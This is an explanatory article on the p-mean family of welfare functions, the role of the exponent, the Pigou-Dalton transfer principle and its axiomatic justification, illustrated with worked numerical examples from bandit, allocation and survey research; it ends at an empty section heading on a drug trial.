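# The p-mean family of welfare functions in sequential decisions and the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle

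## What the p-mean measures and what the exponent does

A p-mean welfare function combines the benefits to many people into one number, so that a decision-maker can compare overall results. It comes from welfare economics, and computer scientists use it to evaluate algorithms that serve people one after another and must learn or guess as they go.

*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) describes a government programme that installs solar panels on one house after another. Nobody knows at the start which of several panel types works best in the region, and the only way to find out is to install them, so some early households will get poor panels. The programme ends with a list of benefits, one per household, that depends on how the panels were chosen. The list with the highest average may come from using a batch of early households as test subjects, while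 the list that does most for the worst-off household may leave everyone else with less. The p-mean family includes both standards, the average and the benefit to the worst-off household, along with a continuum between them. The exponent p determines which standard is used.

A person's utility is a non-negative number that measures how much that person benefits. Utilities are comparable between people, so a household with utility 6 benefits more than one with utility 4. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, possibly at random. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, write it as a map from each state of a system to a probability for each available action. Because luck affects the results, one can judge a policy ex ante, by each person's expected utility before chance events resolve, or ex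 post, by the utilities people actually end up with, and the two judgements can differ. Regret is the best achievable welfare minus the welfare an algorithm achieves. For the solar programme, the best achievable welfare comes from installing the best panel type everywhere from the first day.

### The formula and its limits

Take n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ. The p-mean averages the p-th powers of the utilities and then undoes the power:

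Mₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the p-mean is the average utility, or utilitarian welfare. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. At p = 0 the expression 1/p is undefined, so *Uniform Welfare Guarantees Under Identical Subadditive Valuations* (Barman and Sundaram, 2020) follows the usual convention of defining the p-mean as its limit as p approaches 0. That limit is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the utilities, also called Nash welfare.

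The p-mean tends to the geometric mean as p tends to 0. Each power uᵖ equals e^(p ln u), which is close to 1 + p ln u when p is close to 0, because e^x is close to 1 + x for small x. The average of the powers is then close to 1 + pL, where L is the average of the logarithms ln u₁ to ln uₙ. Raising 1 + pL to the power 1/p gives a number that tends to e^L as p tends to 0, and e^L is the geometric mean of u₁ to uₙ.

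At the other end, as p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the utility of the worst-off person, which is egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare. If m is the smallest of n people's utilities and p is negative, the largest power is mᵖ, so the average of the powers lies between mᵖ/n and mᵖ. Raising this average to the power 1/p, which reverses the order because 1/p is negative, puts the p-mean between m and m × n^(1/|p|). The factor n^(1/|p|) shrinks to 1 as p falls, but more slowly when there are more people, so an exponent that comes close to the egalitarian standard in a small group may be far from it in a large one. With three people and p = −3, the p-mean can exceed the worst-off person's utility by at most 44 percent. With a million people and the same exponent, it can be up to 100 times that utility.

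Suppose a decision-maker serves three people and can choose the allocation (10, 10, 1), (6, 6, 4) or (5, 5, 5). The p-means of these allocations are as follows.

| p | (10, 10, 1) | (6, 6, 4) | (5, 5, 5) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 5.33 | 5.00 | (10, 10, 1) |
| 0.3 | 5.45 | 5.27 | 5.00 | (10, 10, 1) |
| 0.2 | 5.19 | 5.26 | 5.00 | (6, 6, 4) |
| 0 | 4.64 | 5.24 | 5.00 | (6, 6, 4) |
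| −1 | 2.50 | 5.14 | 5.00 | (6, 6, 4) |
| −2 | 1.71 | 5.04 | 5.00 | (6, 6, 4) |
| −3 | 1.44 | 4.94 | 5.00 | (5, 5, 5) |
| −∞ | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | (5, 5, 5) |

The option with the highest p-mean changes at about p = 0.23 and again at about p = −2.40. Between those values it is (6, 6, 4), so choosing between p = 0 and p = −2 makes no difference here, but choosing between 0 and 0.5 does. How finely one has to choose the exponent depends on the options available, and sometimes one option does tolerably well at every exponent. Barman and Sundaram proved a result of this sort for dividing indivisible goods among people who all value them identically, provided that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. The guarantee is weak, but the same division achieves at least a fortieth of the best possible p-mean for every p up to 1.

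No column in the table rises as p falls. In general, the p-mean never decreases as p increases, and it stays constant only when everyone has the same utility. For two positive exponents p < q, raising numbers to the power q/p is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the q-th powers is at least as large as the average of the p-th powers, itself raised to q/p. Taking q-th roots gives the result, and similar steps cover zero and negative exponents. If the solar programme had installed the best panel type everywhere, every household would have had the same expected benefit, so that ideal would score the same under every exponent. The programme's actual score falls as p falls, so its regret grows. This is why, as Krishna and colleagues point out, a learning algorithm's p-mean regret for p up to 1 is never below its ordinary average regret.

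### Exponents above 1, and utilities of zero

The exponent sets the rate at which one person's gain makes up for another's loss. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives this rate for the same family in a different notation. In terms of p, a small gain to a person with utility uᵢ makes up for a loss (uⱼ/uᵢ)^(1−p) times as large to a person with utility uⱼ. In the allocation (10, 10, 1), a small gain to the person at 1 makes up for an equal loss to a person at 10 when p = 1, a loss ten times as large when p = 0, and a loss a hundred times as large when p = −1.

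At p = 2, a small gain to the person at 1 counts only a tenth as much as the same gain to the person at 10. When p is above 1, greater inequality therefore raises the score even if the total stays the same. For example, moving one unit from one person to another changes (5, 5, 5) to (6, 5, 4) and raises the score at p = 2 from 5 to 5.07. As p goes to plus infinity, the score approaches the utility of the best-off person. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle says that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off person that narrows the gap between them must not lower welfare, which limits the family to p of at most 1.

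When p is 0 or less, the score is 0 if even one person has a utility of exactly 0. At p = 0 the score is the geometric mean, which is 0 whenever any utility is 0. For negative p, 0 raised to the power p is infinite, which again makes the score 0. So (10, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 0) tie at every p of 0 or less, although two people are much better off in the first. At p = 0.5 they score 4.44 and 0.44. The tie is a problem for an algorithm that starts with nothing handed out, because at first every choice scores 0. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, had to add a special step for this reason. As long as someone who still has nothing would get value from the arriving item, that person receives it.

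Negative utilities are a worse problem, because a fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) restricts measures built on the geometric mean to non-negative expected values. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the formula to make learning agents take one another's rewards into account, and says it becomes "problematic when the rewards are negative".

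Adding a constant to everyone's utility to make all the numbers positive can change the ranking. Adding 10 to every utility in the example gives the allocations (20, 20, 11), (16, 16, 14) and (15, 15, 15). Their geometric means are 16.39, 15.30 and 15, so the lopsided allocation that came last at p = 0 now comes first, although only the zero point has changed. Multiplying all utilities by a common positive factor keeps the ranking the same, because it multiplies every score by that factor. Anyone who uses a p-mean with p below 1 needs a meaningful zero, such as no treatment or no income, because the exponent alone does not determine the ranking.

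### The score as an equal share

A p-mean has the same units as the utilities it averages, and if everyone has utility 5, every p-mean is 5. The p-mean of (10, 10, 1) at p = 0 is 4.64, so a society that uses that exponent would be equally satisfied with 4.64 for each of the three people. In exchange for equality, it would accept a drop in total utility from 21 to about 13.9, or about a third. At p = −1, it would accept 2.5 each, a loss of nearly two thirds. At p = 1, it would accept no loss.

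The British economist Anthony Atkinson introduced the idea in a 1970 paper on measuring income inequality, where he called the figure the "equally distributed equivalent" income. In a tribute to Atkinson, Aaberge et al. (2017) credit the paper with radically changing how economists think about the subject. They add that he would have reminded readers of Kolm, who independently published similar ideas in 1969.

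*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) recounts that Atkinson modelled his approach on the theory of risk. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount a person would accept in its place, and a cautious person would accept less than the gamble's average. If the gamble is an equal chance of being any one of the three people in (10, 10, 1), the certainty equivalent is the p-mean, with a lower p for a more cautious person. The parallel is mathematical, and one can accept the formula without accepting that a preference about one's own risks should settle how to treat other people.

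Atkinson's index of inequality is one minus the ratio of the equivalent income to the average income. *The effect of housewife labor on gdp calculations* (2023) repeats his illustration that an index of 0.30 means 70 percent of present national income, equally shared, would give the same social welfare. At p = 0, the index is 0.34 for (10, 10, 1), 0.02 for (6, 6, 4), and 0 for (5, 5, 5).

A change that raises the p-mean can also raise the Atkinson index of inequality. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) gives an example with eight incomes: 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Raising only the 20 to 25 lowers the index for moderate exponents but raises it once p is below −2.9. At such exponents the poorest person dominates the calculation, and that person is now further below the average. The p-mean rises at every exponent, because one income has gone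 up and none has gone down.

Creedy also shows that observers who all dislike inequality can disagree about a change at the bottom. If the lowest income falls from 5 to 4 and the next rises from 10 to 15, the index falls for p above about −0.55 and rises for p below it. He advises testing a tax reform at a range of exponents, since one or two values can make it look progressive when a more inequality-averse judge would call it regressive. The same advice applies to any use of p-means.

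Atkinson applied the formula to incomes, whereas here it applies to utilities. With incomes, a low exponent can reflect both that an extra pound benefits a rich person less and that society cares more about the poor. If the utilities already account for the smaller benefit to the rich, p reflects only society's greater concern for the poor. An exponent that seems reasonable for incomes may therefore not be reasonable for utilities.

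### One parameter under several names

Several fields arrived at this family separately, and their parameters do not all run in the same direction.

| Name | Usual symbol | In terms of p | Plain average | Geometric mean | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-mean, generalized mean, power mean | p | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| CES welfare | ρ | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Atkinson's inequality aversion | ε | 1 − p | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
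| Alpha-fairness | α | 1 − p | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| Elasticity of substitution | σ | 1/(1 − p) | ∞ | 1 | 0 |

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, a term economists first used for formulas for production and consumption. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, trace CES welfare functions to Atkinson and write them without dividing by n. For a fixed number of people, this does not change any ranking, but the score can no longer be read as an equal share. They also call ρ the "inequality aversion" parameter, although aversion to inequality increases as ρ falls. Yang and colleagues use a more general version in which each person has a weight, and treat the p-mean as the case where all the weights are equal.

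Alpha-fairness comes from the study of how to share capacity among users of communication networks. Its standard form sums u^(1−α)/(1 − α) over all users, or the logarithms of their utilities when α = 1. At α = 2 our three allocations score −1.2, −0.583 and −0.6. These scores rank the allocations in the same order as the p = −1 row above, but they are hard to interpret on their own. Tu and colleagues convert them by averaging instead of adding and then applying the inverse power, which gives exactly the p-mean with p = 1 − α.

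This translation preserves rankings but not percentage differences. At p = 0, the geometric mean of (6, 6, 4) is 13 percent higher than that of (10, 10, 1), but its sum of logarithms is only 8 percent higher. A guarantee that an algorithm comes within 10 percent of the best alpha-fair score is therefore not equivalent to the same guarantee for the p-mean.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) applies the p-mean to the problem of how many questions a chatbot should ask a user before answering. Questions annoy people, but without them the system guesses from majority taste and serves unusual users badly. The paper writes the welfare function with a parameter γ equal to 1 − p and applies it to realized utilities, so the judgement is ex post. One simulation used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, with ten yes-or-no facts to learn about each person. Each question reduced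 utility by 0.3 times the value of a correct guess. The best number of questions was 4 at p = 1, 9 at p = −4 and all 10 at p = −9.

Putting more weight on the worst-off can also reduce the best number of questions to ask. In the theoretical model of Park and colleagues, each question lowers utility by as much as a correct guess raises it. When the noise in people's tastes is low, the best number of questions first rises as p falls, then drops back to zero. Asking every question would treat everyone equally but leave everyone with a utility of 0.

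### Whose benefits enter the average

The formula takes a list of numbers but does not specify how to obtain them. When decisions are made in sequence, there are at least three ways to construct the list, and the choice among them can matter as much as the exponent.

The solar programme is a bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it must learn by trying them. Krishna and colleagues treat every round as a new household, so the list has one entry per round, which is the expected benefit of the panel that household gets. A household that gets a poor panel early on does not get a better one later, because later panels go to other households.

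A food bank may distribute donations over time among a fixed set of pantries. Yang and colleagues compute each recipient's average allocation per round over the whole period, then take the p-mean of those averages. Tu and colleagues do much the same for taxi drivers on a ride-hailing platform, using each driver's expected total income with later income discounted. Under either approach, later allocations can make up for a round in which a recipient gets nothing.

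One can also take the p-mean of a fixed group's benefits at each step and then average these scores over time. This suits decisions that affect everyone at once. Krishna and colleagues contrast their set-up with that of Hossain, Micha and Shah, in which each choice gives every member of a group a reward, and the rewards may differ between members.

A small example shows how the three differ. Two people receive benefits in each of two weeks under one of three plans, and the exponent is always 0. For comparison, the top row treats the four benefits as if they went to four different people.

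| What enters the geometric mean | Taking turns: 9 and 1, then 1 and 9 | Good week, bad week: 9 and 9, then 1 and 1 | Steady: 4 and 4, then 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who each appear once | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Two people's averages over both weeks | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Two people's benefits each week, with the weekly scores then averaged | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Taking turns scores very well on long-run averages but poorly on weekly scores. A good week followed by a bad one does fine on both, because both people share the bad week and the good week offsets it one for one. If the four benefits belong to four different people, no benefit can offset another, and the steady plan scores highest. None of these ways of scoring is right in general. Long-run totals make sense for a driver, who can live on Friday's fares the following Monday. They make much less sense for meals or urgent medical care, because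 having plenty next week does not undo going without now.

The exponent can become irrelevant when welfare is judged ex ante, from each participant's expected long-run total. Tu and colleagues prove this for interchangeable participants, who have the same possible rewards, dynamics and starting prospects. Randomly shuffling who plays which part in a policy leaves the average expected total unchanged but gives everyone the same expected total, and all p-means coincide when the totals are equal. For every p up to 1, it is therefore enough to maximize the average and treat the participants symmetrically. For example, two identical drivers who compete for one lucrative route can toss a coin for it, which gives them the same expected income beforehand, although only one of them gets the route.

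## The Pigou-Dalton principle and the case for this family

The principle that keeps p at or below 1 began as a claim about money, more than half a century before Atkinson's paper. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou made the claim in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) and developed it in *The Economics of Welfare*, which grew out of the earlier book. He argued there that moving income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He added the condition that the transfer must not shrink national income. He also considered the objection that rich people are better at enjoying money, and answered that tastes adapt. If poor people's income stays higher for long enough, they, or at the latest their children, learn to make good use of it.

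Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, turned the claim into a test for measures of inequality. He assumed that welfare adds up across people, that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and that each extra pound produces less welfare than the last. Under these assumptions, a transfer from a richer to a poorer person reduces inequality as long as it is smaller than the gap between their incomes. With incomes of 10 and 2, any transfer below 8 narrows the gap, a transfer of 4 closes it, and a transfer of 8 swaps the two incomes. The standard deviation passed the test, but some popular measures failed. For example, the mean deviation, the average distance from the average income, stays the same if a tax on people just above the average pays for "additional comforts for millionaires".

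Dalton's paper also contains two members of the p-mean family, fifty years before Atkinson. If welfare is the logarithm of income, his method compares the arithmetic mean of incomes with their geometric mean (p = 0). If welfare is a constant minus the reciprocal of income, the harmonic mean (p = −1) appears instead. He preferred the reciprocal because the logarithm lets welfare grow without limit as people get richer. Both formulas were guesses about how money produces welfare, not views about who should count for more.

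### From money to utility

The modern principle is about utility itself. In Moulin's version (*Cardinal Welfarism*, 2002), the transfer may even reverse which of the two people is better off, provided that both end up strictly between the two starting levels.

Whether a utilitarian favours an equalising transfer can depend on whether income or utility is transferred. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their income, and two people have incomes of 81 and 1. Their utilities are 9 and 1, which total 10. If they share the money equally, each has an income of 41 and a utility of about 6.4. The total rises to 12.8, so a utilitarian favours the transfer. But if utility itself could be transferred, moving from 9 and 1 to 5 and 5 would leave the total at 10, and the utilitarian would be indifferent. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*,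 make the general point that under utilitarianism the distribution of a fixed total of utility doesn't matter, but income inequality still can.

The utilitarian in this example would rank income distributions by the sum of the square roots of incomes, which gives the same ranking as the p-mean at p = 0.5. So someone who applies an exponent below 1 to incomes may still be a utilitarian.

Stating the transfer principle in terms of utility also avoids a problem that arises with goods. When there is only one good, it is obvious what counts as a transfer from a richer to a poorer person. Trannoy and Fleurbaey show that when there are several, even minimal differences in people's preferences bring versions of the transfer principle into conflict with the Pareto principle, which approves of changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. Using utility removes this conflict, but only if we can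 compare utilities between people.

### Where a transfer raises the p-mean

The proof for p-means needs only the effect of a small gain. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, gives the derivative. With n people who count equally, a small gain to a person with utility u raises the score by the gain multiplied by

(1/n) × (u / Mₚ)^(p−1)

Here Mₚ is the current p-mean, which is the same for everyone, so only the factor u^(p−1), the person's marginal weight, can differ between people. This weight falls as u rises if p is below 1, is constant if p = 1, and grows with u if p is above 1.

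We can divide a transfer into many tiny steps. If p is below 1, each step moves utility from where it has less weight to where it has more, as long as the receiver is still below the giver. Each step therefore raises the p-mean, and so does the whole transfer up to the point of equality. A transfer can also go past equality and still narrow the gap. Moving 6 units from a person at 10 to a person at 2 leaves them at 4 and 8, while moving 2 units leaves them at 8 and 4. The p-mean does not depend on which person has which utility, so the two transfers have the same effect on it.

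A transfer that narrows the gap between two people leaves the score unchanged at p = 1 and lowers it when p is above 1. For example, moving one unit from a person at 10 to the person at 1 changes the allocation (10, 10, 1) to (9, 10, 2). The score rises from 4.64 to 5.65 at p = 0 and from 2.50 to 4.22 at p = −1. It stays at 7 at p = 1 and falls from 8.19 to 7.85 at p = 2.

The weak form of the principle therefore holds for every p ≤ 1. The strict form, which requires the transfer to raise welfare, holds in fewer cases.

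| Exponent | All utilities positive | Utilities of zero allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | Weak form only | Weak form only |
| Between 0 and 1 | Strict form | Strict form |
| 0 or any finite negative number | Strict form | Weak form only, with three or more people |
| −∞ | Weak form only, with three or more people | Weak form only, with three or more people |

Egalitarian welfare, which is the lowest utility, rises when a Pigou-Dalton transfer goes to the single worst-off person, but other transfers leave it unchanged. Going from (10, 6, 1) to (9, 7, 1) narrows the gap between the first two people, but the lowest utility is still 1. Welfare also stays the same if the receiver is tied for the lowest utility with someone whose utility doesn't change. With only two people, every Pigou-Dalton transfer raises the lowest utility, because the receiver is always the only person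 at the bottom.

Zeros cause a similar failure at finite exponents of 0 or less, because one person with zero utility makes the score 0. Going from (10, 6, 0) to (9, 7, 0) changes nothing. Giving that unit to the third person instead produces (9, 6, 1) and raises the score at p = 0 from 0 to 3.78. For these exponents, strictness fails exactly when someone other than the receiver has zero utility. Cousins concludes that the strict form rules out p = 1 and the infinite exponents, leaving every finite p below 1. This is correct for positive utilities, but his definitions also allow zeros, and with three or more people the strict form then leaves only exponents strictly between 0 and 1.

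Moulin describes the limit of the family at its egalitarian end as leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off people in two allocations and, if they are tied, goes on to the next worst-off. Leximin satisfies the transfer principle strictly. For example, it prefers (9, 7, 1) to (10, 6, 1) because 7 is more than 6. The limit of the scores, however, is only the lowest utility, which is 1 in both allocations, so it ranks them equally. Both descriptions are correct, because the limit of the rankings can break ties that the limit of the scores cannot.

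### How wasteful a transfer may be

So far the receiver has gained everything the giver lost, but in practice some of it is usually lost along the way. A nurse who spends the afternoon driving to one remote patient sees fewer patients nearby, and the remote patient may gain less than the others lose. The marginal weights determine how much loss is acceptable.

Suppose the giver has k times the receiver's utility, and only a share s of a small transfer arrives. The receiver's marginal weight is k^(1−p) times the giver's, so the gain and the loss balance when

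s = (1/k)^(1−p)

If a larger share arrives, the transfer raises the p-mean. If a smaller share arrives, it lowers it.

| Giver's utility relative to receiver's | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 4 times | 100% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.39% |
| 10 times | 100% | 32% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

This table may be the easiest way to see what a value of p implies for someone who finds an exponent hard to picture. A person who chooses p = −1 agrees that it is worth taking 100 small units from someone with four times the receiver's utility to deliver 7 to the receiver. At p = −3, taking the same 100 units is worth it to deliver less than half a unit.

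The shares in the table apply only to small transfers. A larger transfer narrows the gap between giver and receiver, so a larger share of each later unit must reach the receiver. If a giver at 8 gives up 3 units to help a receiver at 2, the receiver must get about 68 percent of those units at p = 0.5, 40 percent at p = 0 and 12 percent at p = −1 to keep the p-mean from falling. For a small transfer between the same two people, the shares would be 50, 25 and 6.25 percent.

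The formula ignores everyone else's utilities and the absolute level of the two people's utilities, so a transfer from someone with utility 400 to someone with utility 100 is allowed to waste the same fraction as a transfer from someone with 4 to someone with 1. Both features come from the assumptions that single out the p-mean family, and one can object to either.

### Why the formula uses powers

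Many other formulas also satisfy the transfer principle, so the case for p-means rests on further conditions, or axioms, about how a decision-maker should rank lists of utilities. Kevin Roberts's *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980) is a standard reference on how the possible rankings depend on which comparisons between people make sense, and Moulin gives a textbook derivation of the family. The ranking must be complete and consistent, and it may use no information except the utilities. Five more conditions narrow the possible rankings to those given by p-means.

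| Condition | What it requires | An example it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Swapping two people's utilities leaves welfare the same | Extra weight for a named person |
| Monotonicity | A gain to one person, with no loss to anyone else, raises welfare | The lowest utility alone |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in utilities do not overturn a clear preference | Leximin |
| Independence of unconcerned people | People who fare the same under both options do not affect the choice | The average multiplied by the lowest utility |
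| Independence of common scale | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the ranking the same | The sum of utilities and their squares |

Without symmetry, one gets p-means with a different weight for each person. Monotonicity excludes the egalitarian standard, which judges an outcome by its lowest utility, because a gain to anyone else leaves that utility unchanged. The egalitarian standard is therefore a limit of the family rather than a full member. Continuity excludes leximin, which prefers (1.01, 2) and even (1.0001, 2) to (1, 100), but prefers (1, 100) to (1, 2).

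Independence of unconcerned people is the most consequential of the five. A rule that scores allocations by multiplying the average utility by the lowest meets the other four conditions for positive utilities, and the weak transfer principle too, but its choices can depend on the utility of someone they don't affect. Suppose two people can have either 9 and 3 or 5 and 4, and a third person's utility is the same either way. If the third person has 1, the lowest utility is 1 under both options, so a planner using this rule goes by the average and picks 9 and 3. If the third person has 20, the planner picks 5 and 4. Moulin defends the condition on practical grounds, arguing that without it nobody could settle a dispute between two people before establishing exactly who else belongs to the society.

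For three or more people, this condition together with symmetry, monotonicity and continuity implies that outcomes are ranked by the sum g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where g is the same increasing function for everyone. With only two people, the condition adds nothing, as Blackorby and colleagues note. If one of them is unconcerned, the choice affects only the other, and monotonicity already settles it.

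Independence of common scale then determines g. Assume for simplicity that g has a continuous derivative g′. If one person has utility a and another has b, a small loss to the first is offset by a gain to the second of g′(a)/g′(b) times that loss. If multiplying all utilities by λ never changes the ranking, it cannot change this ratio, so g′(λa)/g′(λb) = g′(a)/g′(b). Setting b = 1 and writing h(x) for g′(x)/g′(1) gives h(λa) = h(λ)h(a), and the only continuous positive functions with this property are powers of x. So g′(u) is proportional to u^(p−1) for some p, and g(u) is uᵖ/p, or ln u when p = 0, up to constants. Sums of g rank allocations exactly as p-means do, because averaging and taking the 1/p-th power only turns the sum into the equal-share figure.

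Two other well-known welfare functions satisfy the transfer principle but each violate one of these conditions. Gini welfare, which weights people by rank, violates independence of unconcerned people, and Kolm welfare violates independence of common scale.

The scale condition requires that the ranking of allocations not depend on the units of utility. In Moulin's example, it should not matter whether one counts money in cents or in thousands of dollars. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives an example of a rule that violates this condition by adding up everyone's utilities and their squares. Under that rule, (1, 5) and (3, 4) tie at 32, but the first allocation wins by 116 to 114 if all the utilities are doubled, and the second wins if they are halved.

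But the condition also assumes that utility has a meaningful zero point, since ratios between utilities are meaningless without one. Roberts suspects that many people who understand "A is better off than B" would struggle to make sense of "A is three times as well off as B". Nebel (2024) describes a scale with meaningful ratios between people's welfare as the strongest scale on which welfare could plausibly be measured. The p-mean family therefore needs about as much information about welfare as it is reasonable to ask for.

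If people's levels, gains and losses can be compared but the zero point is arbitrary, the middle of the family is ruled out. Roberts points out that a planner who considers (8, 14) exactly as good as (10, 10) must then say the same of (9, 12) and (6, 18). Doubling one person's loss always exactly doubles the gain the other person needs, however unequal the result. Under Nash welfare, a loss of 2 from (10, 10) requires a gain of 2.5, but a loss of 4 requires a gain of about 6.7. With an arbitrary zero and independence of unconcerned people, the only remaining rules are based on the total, the worst-off or the best-off. The transfer principle eliminates the last of these, which leaves the total and the worst-off, the two ends of the family.

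Negative utilities cause a similar problem. One can extend the power formula to them by applying the power to their absolute value, then giving the result a minus sign and a separate weight. For exponents below 1, however, the extended function is convex below zero, so it favours inequality among the worst off. Blackorby and colleagues report that the only inequality-averse version is a sum of utilities in which negative ones have more weight.

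### Why the principle does not select an exponent

The derivation up to this point allows any p, including 2 or 10. The transfer principle adds the requirement that g′ must not increase with utility. Since g′ is proportional to u^(p−1), p must be at most 1, and the principle does not restrict p further. It compares only allocations with the same total among the same number of people, a limit that Dalton stressed. The allocations (10, 10, 1), (6, 6, 4) and (5, 5, 5) have totals of 21, 16 and 15, so the principle cannot rank any two of them. Such choices are typical in sequential problems, where protecting one person usually lowers the others' total utility by more than it raises that person's.

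Narrowing the range of p requires a further judgement, and Cousins examines several that concern extreme cases. If a gain to a person at zero must always raise welfare, p has to be above 0. If welfare must fall to zero whenever one person's utility does, p has to be 0 or less. These requirements are incompatible, but both have some appeal, the first because it prevents one person whom nobody can help from making everyone else's gains worthless, and the second because it makes abandoning anyone completely unacceptable.

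Cousins also considers Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much out of resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. A monster's gains can raise welfare without limit unless p is below 0. For example, if there are two people and one has utility 1, welfare at p = −1 can never exceed 2, whatever the other person's utility. Nash welfare (p = 0) is the only member of the family that falls to zero when any one person's utility does and also rises without limit when any one person's utility does. But it is hard to see why someone who worries about one person's utility falling to zero should accept that one person's gains can raise welfare without limit.

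Limited information can also force the choice of exponent. Roberts recounts that if one can compare gains and losses between people but not their levels, and treats everyone alike, only the utilitarian sum is available. If one can compare levels but not gains and losses, a minimal concern for the worse-off leads to the egalitarian rule. These results show which exponent the available information can support, not that it is morally right.

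### Is the principle right?

Utilitarians accept the weak form of the principle and reject the strict one. They disagree with supporters of lower exponents about whether a lossless transfer of utility is an improvement.

Prioritarianism, which Cousins traces to Derek Parfit and Richard Arneson, is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A p-mean with p below 1 is one way to make this precise, with u^(p−1) as the weight on a benefit to someone with utility u. A Pigou-Dalton transfer moves a unit from someone for whom it matters less to someone for whom it matters more, so prioritarians think it improves the outcome. This argument doesn't assume that equality is valuable in itself, so it avoids a familiar objection to egalitarians, that they must see something good in making the better-off worse off even when this helps nobody. For example, everyone is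 equal in (1, 1, 1), but its p-mean is lower than that of (10, 10, 1) for every finite p.

A utilitarian can answer that the prioritarian counts the same thing twice. If utility measures how much good there is in a person's life, it already reflects the hardship of being badly off, and a unit is worth the same whoever receives it. Harsanyi's theorem, which derives utilitarianism from assumptions about rational choice under risk, gives this position formal support. As the table of wasteful transfers shows, a prioritarian with p = 0 would accept losing almost three quarters of a small benefit to move the rest to someone with a quarter of the giver's utility. The utilitarian can ask for whom that is better. The prioritarian can reply that it is better for the receiver, and that no one experiences the total utility that the transfer reduces.

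The strength of the double-counting objection depends on what the numbers measure. It is strong when the scale has been built so that equal steps are equally good for a person, and the welfare function still discounts the upper steps. It is much weaker when "utility" is a driver's income or the number of items a food pantry receives, since even a utilitarian would want an exponent below 1 for figures like these.

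Surveys of non-philosophers pose a different challenge to the principle of transfers. In *Measurement of Income Inequality*, the economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell (1992) gave students a questionnaire about income inequality, with some questions in numbers and some in words. The answers suggested that not everyone accepts the principle. Amiel and Cowell (1999) extended the work to a large international sample of students. In *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?*, Amiel, Cowell and Slottje (2004) asked economics students at 17 American universities to compare distributions before and after transfers, and analysed the answers by family income, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) surveyed a representative sample of a country's population and tested alternatives to the principle.

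Someone might reasonably disagree with Dalton. If four people have incomes of 1, 5, 9 and 13, moving 2 from the third to the second gives 1, 7, 7 and 13. The two people in the middle are now equal, but the poorest person is further behind the next poorest, and the richest is further ahead of the next richest. Every p-mean with a finite p below 1 rises, but a person who looks at the whole list may still doubt that inequality has gone down.

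Pigou's own claim was narrower than the principle that bears his name. He thought a "less unequal" distribution had a clear meaning for two people but was ambiguous for more. Dalton wrote that one could "safely go further" and apply the two-person principle to any number. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that the early work left several interpretations open, and that the one economists settled on after Atkinson and Kolm may not fit the way people see inequality.

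This evidence against the transfer principle is weaker than it looks. *Measurement of income inequality re-examined* (2016) objects that the original results contain many puzzling and inconsistent answers, so some apparent rejections may only show that respondents misunderstood a question. It also reports that Amiel and Cowell shortened the verbal part of the questionnaire in later studies and accepted the remaining inconsistencies as normal. Most of the questions were also about whether income inequality had fallen, whereas the p-mean requires only the judgement that a transfer of utility does not make things worse overall. Someone could doubt that the distribution 1, 7, 7, 13 is more equal than 1, 5, 9, 13 and still think it no worse.

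Confusion probably does not explain every objection to the principle, and one can reject it consistently. Cousins shows that, given the other axioms, the principle can be replaced with the much weaker assumption that some small transfer from the very best-off to the very worst-off does no harm, which few people would deny. Those who accept this assumption but object to the transfer in the middle must reject one of the other axioms, and the obvious candidate is independence of unconcerned people. If the second and third person were alone, going from 5 and 9 to 7 and 7 would look like a clear improvement. The objectors change their minds because of the other two people, whose incomes stay the same. Amiel and Cowell's 1992 study also suggests this, since the other axiom it found in dispute was decomposability, which links inequality in a whole population to inequality within its parts.

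None of this refutes the principle as a moral claim, because a majority can be wrong about fairness. The disagreement matters more to a public body that wants its exponent to reflect what citizens think. Surveys that estimate people's exponent usually assume that some exponent fits each person, but there may be none that fits a person who cares how the whole list looks.

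## A drug trial judged by the geometric mean

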